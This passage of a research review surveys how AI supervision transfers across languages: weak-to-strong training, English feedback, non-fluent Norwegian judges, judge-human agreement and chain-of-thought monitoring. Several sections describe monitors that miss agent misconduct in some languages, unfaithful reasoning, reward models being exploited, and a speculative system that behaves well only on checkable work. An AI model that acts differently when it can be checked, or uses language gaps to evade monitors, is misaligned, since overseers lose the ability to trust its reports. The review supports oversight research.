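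Finally, researchers could use the weakly trained model and the ceiling model as reward models, train a translator against each, and have bilinguals score the translations throughout training. This would address the question about optimisation that Burns and colleagues left open. Two reward models that differ by a few points on fixed pairs might produce translators of very different quality.

### What changes with the language version

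Whether imitation saliency becomes more realistic depends on what kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. Two supervisors could both be right 60 percent of the time but make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose one knows the answer for 20 percent of the pairs and guesses the rest at random. The only pattern in its labels is the right answer, so with enough labels the student could do far better than 60 percent. Suppose the other always picks the longer translation, which happens to be better in 60 percent of pairs. The student can learn this rule perfectly, in which case its PGR will be zero.

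A supervisor model that knows little Chinese would probably rely on length, numerals and names it recognises. Its errors should be easier for the student to copy than an ordinary small model's, since Burns and colleagues found that students learned errors much faster when these all fell on the longest questions than when they came from a small model. This brings the language version closer to the real oversight problem. Human supervisors would bring it closer still, because the student has read a great deal written by English speakers and may know what convinces them. To test whether the student copies errors, researchers could count how often it agrees with the supervisor on pairs the supervisor got wrong, and compare the result with training on random errors at the same rate.

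Pretraining leakage, however, gets worse. As with the French translator in sandwiching, the student has probably already learned the skill from bilingual people's translations and their complaints about bad ones.

Training the student on separate Chinese and English texts, with all translations removed, would be one way to reduce the leakage. Research on unpaired text shows that a model can learn to translate this way when the texts are similar enough. The student would then have learned how the languages correspond without translations, as the image models learned categories without labels. It would still have learned each language from people, though, and choosing a language with less text wouldn't help much, because the student would also be worse at that language.

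The closest published experiments each lack part of this design. *Stronger Than You Think* (2025) started with hand-written rules for labelling English text. The researchers used DeepL, a commercial translation service, to translate unlabelled foreign text into English, applied the rules, and trained models for the original languages on the resulting labels. For Chinese and Japanese, models trained on human labels needed more than 1,000 examples to do as well. The rules contained no knowledge of Chinese, but DeepL supplied it, so the combined supervisor had some knowledge of the language.

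*Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025) is about classifiers that flag unsafe text in several languages. Data generated with a 0.5-billion-parameter model significantly improved a 1.5-billion-parameter one, but the two differed mainly in size. An experiment in Norwegian, in which judge models that weren't fluent helped train one that was, is closer to the full design.

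## Feedback in English, behaviour in other languages

A developer can also supervise only the work she can read and hope that the good behaviour carries over to the rest. An early example is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human feedback to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that over 96 percent of the training prompts were in English. InstructGPT still followed instructions in other languages, at least some of the time.

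A longer version of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that an automatic classifier labelled about 96 percent of roughly 110,000 prompts as English. It adds that the true share might be 99 percent or more, because the classifier makes mistakes. The other prompts were in at least 20 languages. The raters were mostly English speakers and had instructions to skip anything they lacked the expertise to judge, but some used a translation service to evaluate simple requests in languages they couldn't read. InstructGPT therefore had some supervision in other languages, perhaps on one thousand to a few thousand prompts.

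The published evidence for the effect is a single example. In it, a user asks in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responds with three more writing prompts, while InstructGPT writes the story. The researchers chose the prompt to illustrate the behaviour and didn't measure how often it occurred. They also noticed that InstructGPT often answered in English when the instruction was in another language, and that GPT-3 could do the same tasks with more careful prompting.

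Ouyang and colleagues concluded that alignment methods could in some cases produce the desired behaviour "on inputs that humans did not directly supervise". They considered this important because it would be far too expensive for people to supervise a model on every task, and they called for research on whether the effect persists as models become more capable.

### Does the result need explaining?

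Jan Leike, who helped lead the InstructGPT project, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), that the model had learned to follow instructions across languages but "we don't know why". He recalled asking in German for a summary and getting a good one in English. Models trained to refuse certain requests, however, often failed to do so in new settings, he said. He didn't know why instruction-following carried over and refusal didn't, and doubted that anyone else knew.

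When Leike raised the question on Twitter, some alignment researchers were surprised that he found it puzzling. One argued that following instructions is a single natural task, and that changing the language is like asking someone who has learned to drive a red car to drive a blue one. He contrasted this with a well-known experiment in which a game-playing agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the end of the level. When the experimenters removed the coin, the agent still went to the end. Its training was consistent with two goals, collecting the coin and reaching the end of the level, but he saw only one natural way to extend "follow instructions in English" to Chinese.

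InstructGPT's mistakes suggest that its training was consistent with at least two rules, "do what the user asks" and "do what the user asks, in English". The model often followed the second. Llama 2, a later model trained mostly on English, had the same problem, which largely disappeared after training on a fairly small number of conversations in several languages.

Another reply proposed that a model may handle concepts in parts of the network that all its languages share, and use other parts to convert between these concepts and each language. If feedback mainly changes the shared parts, its effects will appear in every language. A sceptic asked whether anyone had shown that feedback works this way.

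Others separated why a model can use German at all from why it follows German instructions once it can, and found only the first mysterious. But as one participant noted, expecting something isn't the same as knowing how it works. Prehistoric people expected lightning to start fires without knowing how it did. This matters for oversight because a developer who expects good behaviour to carry over only because it did in German can't tell where it will stop.

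### Reward models and preferences in other languages

In controlled experiments for *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on human ratings in one language and used them to improve outputs in another. They tested summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, and chatbot replies in English, Spanish and Russian. They used the reward model either to pick the best of several outputs or to score outputs in reinforcement learning. Native or advanced speakers then compared the results with outputs the same model had produced without the reward model. In the best cases the win rate was above 70 percent, where 50 percent would mean no improvement.

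A reward model trained on another language sometimes worked better than one trained on the same language. Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model may overrate particular words in the language of its training data. A Spanish summariser can exploit this if the overrated words are Spanish, but it has little opportunity to do so if they are English. To test this, they tried to predict reward scores from the words in each text alone. The predictions explained 65 percent of the variation when a reward model judged its own language and 63 percent when it judged another. The difference fits their explanation but is tiny. If they are right, a change of language gives some protection against the kind of exploitation that happened with MetricX, but only where the flaw involves specific words. A bias towards long answers would presumably carry over.

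The experiment still used some supervision in the second language. Before the reward model was used, each model had learned from sample outputs in the language it would write. When the researchers replaced these with machine-translated samples, quality dropped substantially, partly because the translated samples came from a different kind of text. The researchers also tried to predict which language pairs would work best, but failed. English was often the best source language, perhaps because it had more raters and better ratings.

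Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, varied the number of languages in the feedback. They started with Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter model that could already follow instructions in 23 languages but had not been trained on preferences. The two most relevant conditions each used 50,000 prompts, either all in English or divided equally among English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each trained model's answers with the original's in languages left out of the preference training, and could call a tie.

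After English-only training, the new answers won 46.3 percent of these comparisons, apparently about 7 points more than they lost. After training with the same number of prompts spread over five languages, they won 54.9 percent, apparently about 19 points more than they lost. So English feedback helped somewhat, but feedback in five languages helped much more, even for languages that received no feedback. One plausible reason is that habits that earn reward only in English are no longer enough when the feedback covers several languages.

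The training method also mattered. These results come from reinforcement learning with a reward model. With direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of paired answers, adding four languages barely changed the win rate on the languages left out (from 42.9 to 43.3 percent).

Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024), in *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer*, studied an earlier stage of training, in which models learn to follow instructions from examples. Models trained only on English examples could follow instructions in other languages, provided that there were plenty of examples and the researchers took other languages into account when choosing the training settings. Choosing settings this way requires some means of judging the results in those languages.

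### How English training reduces toxic output elsewhere

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, provide some of the clearest evidence of transfer and an explanation for it. They used DPO to train six models on 24,576 English examples, each containing a toxic and a harmless continuation of the same text. They tested the models in 17 languages, using about 1,000 prompts per language that were chosen to provoke toxic text, and generated 25 short continuations of each prompt. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which an automatic classifier found at least one toxic continuation.

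| Model | Before English training | After English training |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3 billion parameters) | 46.8 | 3.9 |
| BLOOM (1.7 billion) | 45.6 | 6.3 |
| BLOOM (7.1 billion) | 49.2 | 14.5 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 55.5 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 64.2 | 20.1 |
| Aya 23 (8 billion) | 56.8 | 23.2 |

These are large reductions, although Llama 3 still produced something toxic for one prompt in five. The larger models probably improved less because the researchers adjusted under 2 percent of their parameters. The training also made every model's text less fluent by an automatic measure, and it made the output of some models less varied. Tests of one BLOOM model in four languages found little damage to its general abilities.

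To explain the transfer, Li and colleagues looked at individual neurons. In the layers they studied, each neuron responds to a pattern in the text and pushes the model towards certain words. The output of a layer is

output = Σ aⱼvⱼ, where aⱼ = σ(kⱼ · x)

Here x is the model's internal representation of the text so far, and kⱼ is the pattern that neuron j responds to. The function σ converts the strength of the match into an activation aⱼ, and vⱼ is what the neuron adds to the representation. Li and colleagues found neurons that responded to toxic prompts in several languages and whose vⱼ promoted toxic words in several languages. Training in English lowered these neurons' activations.

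As an example with invented figures, suppose one such neuron has an activation of 2 on both an English insult and its Spanish equivalent. English training lowers the activation to 0.2. Because the Spanish insult activates the same neuron, the Spanish output improves too. If a Korean insult activates a different neuron, the English training may not affect that neuron.

This supports the theory about shared circuits, at least for toxic language in these models. Earlier research in English found that DPO suppresses the activations that lead to toxic text without removing the model's ability to produce it. Presumably the same limited effect carries over to Spanish.

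### Facts that stay in one language

Models sometimes give a wrong answer in one language about a fact they learned in another. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (Blum, Filippova and colleagues, 2025) investigates why by training tiny models, typically with about two million parameters, on invented facts about when and where people were born and died. Some facts appeared in two artificial languages and the rest in only one. The researchers then tested whether a model could recall the single-language facts in the other language.

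All the models recalled more than 99 percent of facts in the language they had learned them in. Accuracy in the other language ranged from 40 to 100 percent. The difference arose early in training, when some models came to represent a fact similarly in both languages and others kept the two versions apart. Blum and colleagues measured this with a score:

unification = average of sim(X, Y) / sim(X, X)

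X and Y are a model's representations of the same fact in the two languages, and sim measures how similar they are. For example, if versions of a fact have an average similarity of 0.8 within one language and 0.2 across languages, the score is 0.25. The score's correlation with accuracy in the other language was above 0.94.

Separation became more likely when the language was easy to recognise, as Greek is from its alphabet, or when knowing the language helped to predict the answer. Texts in Spanish mention Spanish cities more often than German texts do, so a model can lower its errors early in training by guessing a Spanish city whenever the text is in Spanish. When the researchers added new facts so that each answer appeared equally often in both languages, recall across languages improved, even though none of the new facts appeared in both. One model recalled every year correctly across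 languages but not every city.

These models are far too small to show how a large model stores its knowledge. But they show that a test in one language can fail to reveal the problem, because models with shared representations and models with separate ones did equally well on it. The unification score can reveal the difference without a test in the second language, but it requires facts already known to be the same in both languages.

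The results on toxicity and on facts are compatible. A concept such as an insult appears often in every language, so a model has many opportunities to learn a single representation of it. A particular person's birthplace may appear only a few times, all in one language.

### Where transfer weakens

The toxicity training had the least effect on mGPT's output in Hindi, Korean and Czech. Li and colleagues think the model represents these languages less like English because it was pretrained on less text in them. They could predict how well the training would carry over to a language from how reliably the model matched English sentences with their translations in that language.

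Other safety training has carried over less well. According to Li and colleagues, earlier studies found that training models to refuse malicious requests had only limited effect in languages with little training data, and one found the same for Chinese. Chinese has plenty of training data, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation. Avoiding toxic language mostly requires the model to suppress certain words, while refusing requires it to recognise what a request is for, and that ability may depend more on the language. A good result for one safety behaviour is therefore not enough to assume the same for another.

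The experiments from 2024 used models that developers have since replaced. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) report a broader study, though it uses reasoning problems instead of human feedback. They trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on puzzles in arithmetic, logic and similar subjects, using a program to check the answers. Each training run used one of 11 languages or a mixture of all of them. The table shows the average improvement, in percentage points, on new puzzles of the same kinds after training in English or in the language of the test. The last column is the gain from training in English divided by the gain from training in the test language.

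| Language of the test | Trained in English | Trained in the test language | Share of the gain from English |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 22.9 | 26.4 | 87% |
| French | 21.8 | 25.6 | 85% |
| Chinese | 20.5 | 27.5 | 75% |
| Bengali | 22.7 | 30.7 | 74% |
| Telugu | 18.9 | 31.2 | 61% |
| Swahili | 17.3 | 32.2 | 54% |

The last column is much like performance gap recovered, with the untrained model as its zero point. English training recovered most of the gain for German and French but only about half for Swahili. Gains were smaller on kinds of puzzle that the training hadn't included, but for several languages, training in English helped about as much there as training in the test language. German scores rose by 8.7 points whether the training was in English or German. For these languages, the added benefit of training in the test language seems to have been mainly on the kinds of puzzle the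 models had practised.

Dobler and colleagues found large drops in performance on other languages or tasks for certain combinations of model and training language, even where most results improved. Average scores hide these drops, and a developer who tested only in English could miss them.

There is also some evidence on whether English is needed. *IRIS* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics in Marathi alone made little or no progress, while adding English produced steady improvement, and concludes that English is a necessary anchor. This seems too strong, since the models in the study by Dobler and colleagues improved a great deal after training on Telugu or Swahili prompts alone. But those models also received extra reward for reasoning in English, so English was still part of their training.

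For moral reasoning, *MET* (2026) found that similarity between languages mattered more than similarity between cultures. Korean and Hindi both put the verb at the end of the sentence, and training in either raised scores in the other by 2.1 points. Training in Chinese raised Korean scores by only 0.8 points, and training in Korean lowered Chinese scores by 0.4, although the two cultures share a Confucian background. These differences are small. More strikingly, training in English or Chinese alone lowered scores in the same language. *MET* suggests that training in one language may reinforce its cultural biases. If so, English feedback on some questions is not a reliable guide even to behaviour in English.

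Models may also behave worse in another language simply because they understand it less well. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) gave five models from different laboratories the same articles in 18 languages, asked the same questions about them, and had the models answer in English. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how many words it shared with a reference answer. On the more demanding questions, the average score was 0.456 when the article was in English and about 17 percent lower across the 16 main comparison languages.

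Languages with less data generally had larger gaps, but Portuguese, which has plenty of data, also showed most of the drop, scoring 0.395. Swahili did slightly better than Portuguese, although it came last in the table above, but the two studies used different models and tasks. A model may read a language reasonably well and still gain little in it from English training, so comprehension scores are a poor substitute for measuring the trained behaviour.

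### From another language to knowledge nobody has

A limited form of Ouyang and colleagues' conclusion has held up well. Models can behave as trained on inputs that nobody supervised, especially when they represent those inputs much like the supervised ones. There is good reason to expect similar representations across languages, because people everywhere write about food, illness and insults, and the training data contains many translations. Pretraining leakage therefore helps here too.

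Wu and colleagues assume that a good English answer is still good after translation into Spanish, which is reasonable for most summaries. A person who grades the English version has in effect graded the Spanish one. This connection is missing for knowledge that no human has. A superhuman drug design, for example, may have no equivalent that anyone can grade.

The language experiments also keep task difficulty the same, since a summary is about as hard to write in German as in English for a model that knows both. Superhuman work would be harder. In the chess experiment by Burns and colleagues, training on easy puzzles didn't help with hard ones. In the AXRP interview, Leike said he had originally wanted to avoid relying on models to generalise to new kinds of tasks, because neural networks do this poorly and nobody understands it well. His team had since begun to study whether they could learn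 to predict and improve this kind of generalisation.

A more basic problem is that successful transfer doesn't show which rule a model has learned. If English speakers reward answers that are both correct and convincing, the model might learn to give correct answers or to give convincing ones, and a German speaker's approval of its German answers would fit both rules.

Dobler and colleagues measured a harmless version of this ambiguity. In some runs they rewarded models for reasoning in the language of the prompt, but all the prompts were in a single language, such as Chinese. The models could have learned either "reason in Chinese" or "reason in the user's language". On prompts in languages absent from training, they reasoned in the training language 51 percent of the time and in the user's language 35 percent. Models trained on all 11 languages consistently used the user's language, even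 when it was new to them. Varied training resolved the ambiguity because the two rules gave different results and only one of them earned the reward. A developer can't separate correct answers from convincing ones this way if no one can mark the added examples.

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, found that such mistaken rules are common in reward models. They tested 69 kinds of change between the training and test examples, in eight categories. By default, the reward models favoured personas that resembled internet text instead of learning to judge whether an answer followed the instructions. Methods that used the models' internal representations did better than ordinary training but still often failed. Reward models stronger than those of 2023 may do better, but the experiment shows why a good result in French is weak evidence about more distant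 cases.

The two conditions that kept facts separate by language in the study by Blum and colleagues could also apply to superhuman work. A capable system could probably recognise which tasks people can check, just as a small model recognises Greek. Recognising them would also help it earn reward if mistakes lowered its reward only on those tasks. It might then learn to treat checkable and uncheckable work differently, and feedback on checkable work might have little effect on the rest. This is speculation based on tiny models that memorised birthplaces. But if it happened, the system could still do perfectly on every task people can check, as those models did when tested in the language they had learned each fact in.

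## Norwegian: a fluent model trained with judges that are not fluent

Feedback in English can make a model more helpful in other languages, but it doesn't ensure that the model writes those languages well. Norwegian has about five million speakers and no hand-written set of examples for training an assistant, so developers usually machine-translate English examples. The resulting models tend to write Norwegian that sounds translated. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model on the judgments of a second model that reads Norwegian well but writes it badly. The trained model wrote far better Norwegian than its judge.

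### Three models with one ancestor

The student was NorMistral, which Samuel and others had made earlier by training the 12-billion-parameter model Mistral Nemo on a large amount of Norwegian text. Samuel and colleagues first taught it to hold a conversation, using 1,000 English examples. They then trained two copies in different ways.

One copy was trained with reinforcement learning. It wrote eight answers to each Norwegian prompt, a judge scored each answer from 1 to 10, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. The judge was the official chat version of Mistral Nemo, chosen so that the copy couldn't learn fluency from a more fluent model. It scored answers on correctness, style, safety, reasoning and length, but not separately on fluency. It also saw a human-written English answer and was instructed to give at most 2 points to an answer in the wrong language.

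The other copy learned to imitate those human answers after a translation model had put them into Norwegian.

Five native speakers compared the two copies and the judge on 100 prompts. They ignored accuracy and considered only whether the text read as if a Norwegian had written it. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model won, with ties counting as half a win.

| | Against reinforcement learning | Against translated examples | Against the judge |
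|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | n/a | 67.5 | 91.8 |
| Translated examples | 32.5 | n/a | 87.5 |
| Judge (Mistral Nemo) | 8.2 | 12.5 | n/a |

The two trained copies tied about a third of the time. The copy trained on translations mostly wrote well but made occasional slips, such as *på en natt i mai*, a literal rendering of "on a night in May", where Norwegian would leave out *på* ("on").

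Samuel and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with seven other judges. They measured fluency with an automatic scorer, which agreed with the native speakers on 85.5 percent of the pairs where the speakers had a preference. The table shows results for six of the eight judges.

| Judge | Judge's reading comprehension | Judge's fluency | Trained model's fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 89.6 | 39.0 | 93.1 |
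| Qwen 2.5 72B | 92.0 | 50.7 | 92.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4 | 62.8 | 92.9 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 87.5 | 67.0 | 92.2 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 90.0 | 83.4 | 94.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.7 | 84.2 | 93.5 |

The judge's fluency made almost no difference (the correlation across all eight was 0.067). But every judge answered at least 86 percent of the reading questions correctly, so they could all read Norwegian. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen with a judge that couldn't follow the answers.

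### Why a model's own answers preserve its fluency

Training on translated examples makes every phrase in them more likely, including the awkward ones. Reinforcement learning only makes phrases that the model already writes more or less likely. If the judge scores answers on their content, awkward phrases don't become more likely on average.

A simplified case with one choice, between a natural phrase and an awkward one, shows the size of the difference. Let p be the probability that the model writes the natural phrase. Each training step changes the log-odds of that phrase, log(p / (1 − p)), in proportion to

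translated examples: q − p

own answers: p(1 − p) × (average score with natural phrase − average score with awkward phrase)

where q is the share of the examples that contain the natural phrase. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model writes the natural phrase 99 percent of the time and the translations contain it 70 percent of the time. The translated examples push the model away from it with a strength of 0.29, and keep pushing until it writes the awkward phrase 30 percent of the time. With its own answers and an indifferent judge, the push is zero. Even if the judge favours the awkward phrase by a full point, the push is only about 0.01, because the model so rarely writes it.

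That push would grow as the phrase became more common, so a judge with a consistent preference for awkward Norwegian could still make the student less fluent. Samuel and colleagues also penalised the student for moving far from its starting point, which limits such drift.

Their measurements fit this account. During reinforcement learning the fluency score settled at around 93 within 50 steps and stayed there, while training on translations lowered it. When they also translated the 1,000 opening examples into Norwegian and then applied reinforcement learning as before, final fluency was 91.0 instead of 94.2, so reinforcement learning apparently didn't repair the harm. Translation quality also mattered. Models trained on the output of five different translation systems scored between 68.2 and 85.7, and the largest system gave the best result. A good enough translator might remove most of the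 disadvantage.

### What the judge taught

The student already had a fluency score of 87.5, against the judge's 67, before the judge had scored anything. Its final score of 92 is therefore a less striking case of a weak supervisor training a strong model than the gap between the two suggests. Samuel and colleagues attribute the later rise to the language of the student's answers, since the English examples had left it prone to answering Norwegian prompts in English. The judge corrected this with a rule that requires only the ability to tell Norwegian from English.

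So this supervision left the model's fluency alone. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, the weak model labelled the same task on which they tested the student. Samuel and colleagues draw a parallel with that work, but they also write that their training preserves fluency and that a model cannot suddenly learn it, at least without a reward for it.

The judge did supervise the content of the answers, which may count as weak supervision of a skill. The evidence for this is weaker, because the native speakers were told to disregard content, and another language model picked the better answer in the tests of writing ability. The judge also had a human-written answer for comparison, which nobody could supply for superhuman work.

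A stricter experiment could start with the copy trained on translations, have Mistral Nemo score fluency itself, and ask native speakers whether the Norwegian improved. If it did, a judge that writes poor Norwegian would have taught the model to write it well, or at least drawn out good writing from a model already trained on plenty of it.

The result suggests that supervisors who lack a skill may do less harm by choosing among a model's outputs than by giving it examples to imitate. This works only if their preferences don't conflict with the skill, and the preferences of the raters who favoured literal translations would conflict with it.

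### How often judge models agree with native speakers

Even if a judge does not change a model's fluency, it still has to judge content correctly. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) reports a joint test by national AI safety institutes and other government bodies. Two open models, both now old, answered prompts in ten languages on topics such as private information and crime. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people fluent in the language then did the same.

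The judge disagreed with the annotators on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers, 15.0 percent of the Telugu, 10.6 percent of the Mandarin, 8.9 percent of the Farsi, 8.3 percent of the French and 6.7 percent of the Korean. In the other four languages, which included English and Swahili, it disagreed on at most 5 percent. The amount of training data can't explain this order, since Japanese has far more of it than Swahili. Most languages had only a few annotators, whose standards may have differed. The institutes took care to keep the judge's labels separate in their next exercise, which suggests that the annotators may have seen them in this one.

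The judge and the human annotator disagreed most often about answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named man and asked about testing its DNA. The model explained what the sample would need and recommended getting legal advice. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the annotator rejected it. Training a model on such a judge's scores could teach it to open with a warning and then help with anything.

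Judges do better on simpler questions. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) had native speakers of five Indian languages each review 320 of a judge model's decisions about whether an answer was a refusal. Agreement was almost perfect except in Telugu, where the reviewer rejected 68 of the decisions (21 percent). In all 68, the judge had classified the answer as a refusal, but the reviewer thought the model had complied. Four of the 16 prompts produced 46 of these disagreements. The disagreement rate on the other twelve was about 9 percent, so a judge can have serious trouble with particular texts in a language it otherwise handles fairly well.

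*M-GATE* found almost no decline in languages with less data. The correlation between the average scores of three judge models and three people was 0.80 for languages with the most data and 0.78 for those with the least. Averaging over three judges may partly explain this, because it removes some of their individual errors.

Other results are much worse. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports agreement scores from earlier studies, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one study, agreement between judges and people averaged 0.49 when they compared two answers and 0.31 when they scored one answer at a time, and it was especially low in Marathi, Bengali, Punjabi and Odia. In another, agreement was 0.69 to 0.75 when the judge had a reference answer and 0.63 to 0.68 when it did not. The judge in the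 Norwegian experiment had a reference answer, so it was probably more reliable than it would have been without one. Some of the reviewed studies used a judge without comparing its judgments with people's.

### Carrying a judge from English to other languages

Human judgments are easiest to collect in English, so a developer might calibrate a judge in English and use it in other languages. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (Sheth, Jonke and colleagues, 2026) does this by splitting the judgment into parts. The judge's task was to decide whether an answer or a summary is faithful to its source text.

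A language model first lists general concepts that matter for the task, such as accuracy and attribution, and writes several questions about each. For every text, the judge then answers each question with a score from 1 to 10. The scores for one concept are averaged:

concept score = sum of the scores for its questions / number of questions

Finally, the researchers train a small neural network on human-labeled English texts to turn the concept scores into a verdict. They apply the same questions and network to other languages, and use human labels in those languages only to measure the result.

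The table shows one large judge model's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on faithful texts and its accuracy on unfaithful ones. Guessing would score 50.

| Task and language | Judge asked directly | Judge with criteria and English labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, German | 77.2 | 79.7 |
| Answers, French | 77.5 | 84.3 |
| Answers, Spanish | 77.5 | 80.0 |
| Answers, Hindi | 74.4 | 82.2 |
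| Summaries, French | 74.3 | 82.4 |
| Summaries, Spanish | 77.9 | 85.5 |
| Summaries, Swahili | 73.0 | 79.0 |
| Summaries, Thai | 72.6 | 75.1 |
| Summaries, Arabic | 69.7 | 74.6 |
| Summaries, Hindi | 68.0 | 70.0 |
| Summaries, Burmese | 70.2 | 67.7 |
| Summaries, Amharic | 54.7 | 64.7 |

The method helped in every language except Burmese. Amharic gained ten points, but a judge that scores 65 there is still a poor supervisor.

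Sheth and colleagues also had the judge combine its own criterion scores without any English labels. For summaries, the average was 74.3 without the labels, 74.9 with them, and 70.1 when the judge was asked directly, so nearly all of the gain came from asking smaller questions. For answers, most of the gain came from the labels (77.2 without them and 81.5 with them). Human judgment in English therefore seems to carry over, but more for answers than for summaries.

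This may fail for languages like Burmese. The researchers worked out which questions best predicted the human labels in each language, and Burmese was among the least similar to English. A network that has learned from English which questions matter will weigh them badly in such a language. The researchers warn that the method may also fail where standards differ between cultures, and a developer would need some labels in the new language to find out.

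### Reading another model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can have a second model monitor that reasoning for signs of misconduct. If the monitor reads Telugu less well than English, it might miss more misconduct when the reasoning is in Telugu.

The institutes' next exercise comes closest to testing this. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of private information, which two AI agents attempted in nine languages. Two judges read the full record of each attempt, including the agent's reasoning before every action. Depending on the language, the larger judge disagreed with human annotators on 15 to 36 percent of attempts. The smaller one, which its developer supports only in English, disagreed on 23 to 41 percent. The UK AI Security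 Institute puts the averages at about 23 and 28 percent.

Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The judges were usually too lenient, although in Mandarin both were stricter than the annotators. In one task, an agent had to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless. One judge noted that an agent had begun a harmful task but still recorded the response as an outright refusal.

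These figures don't isolate the effect of language on the judges. The agents behaved differently in each language, and one of them kept to Telugu in only about half of its Telugu tasks. The judges read actions and results along with the reasoning.

*The Fragility of Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Across Typologically Diverse Languages* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues) tested whether the reasoning itself is honest. The study gave 16 models multiple-choice questions in 13 languages, with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. When a model chose that answer, its reasoning did not honestly show that the hint was the cause 95.9 percent of the time on average. The failures were strongest in languages with less data, but failure rates were close to the maximum nearly everywhere, which leaves little room to see an effect of language.

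The figure also isn't the share of cases that a monitor would miss. In one example, a model worked out the right answer to a chemistry question, then turned to the hint, a formula with two undefined quantities, and made up values for them that led to the wrong answer. Onyame and colleagues count this as unfaithful, but anyone reading the reasoning could see the model following the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues for treating the two separately, since evidence that reasoning is honest doesn't establish that a monitor can detect problems in it, or the reverse.

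Translating the reasoning for the monitor might help. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gave models reasoning written in Swahili or Telugu and had them answer from it. The models were usually more accurate when the researchers had first translated the reasoning into English. But they were using it to solve problems, not checking it for misconduct, and a translator can hide the detail that matters, as Oksanen's did when it restored "must".

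A direct test would give one monitor the same reasoning in several languages, and in translation, and count what it misses in each version. Nobody seems to have published one. Proposed measures of readable reasoning mostly penalise unfamiliar languages instead. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives reasoning a legibility score of zero if it switches from the prompt's language, on the grounds that a monitor should flag an unexpected switch. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers report whether a person with the user's language abilities could follow the reasoning without outside help.

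Models don't easily meet such standards. Qi, Chen and colleagues found in *When Models Reason in Your Language* that even the most advanced models they tested often reverted to English or produced fragmented reasoning in other languages. Making the models reason in the user's language lowered their accuracy, so a developer may have to choose between reasoning the user can check and more accurate answers.
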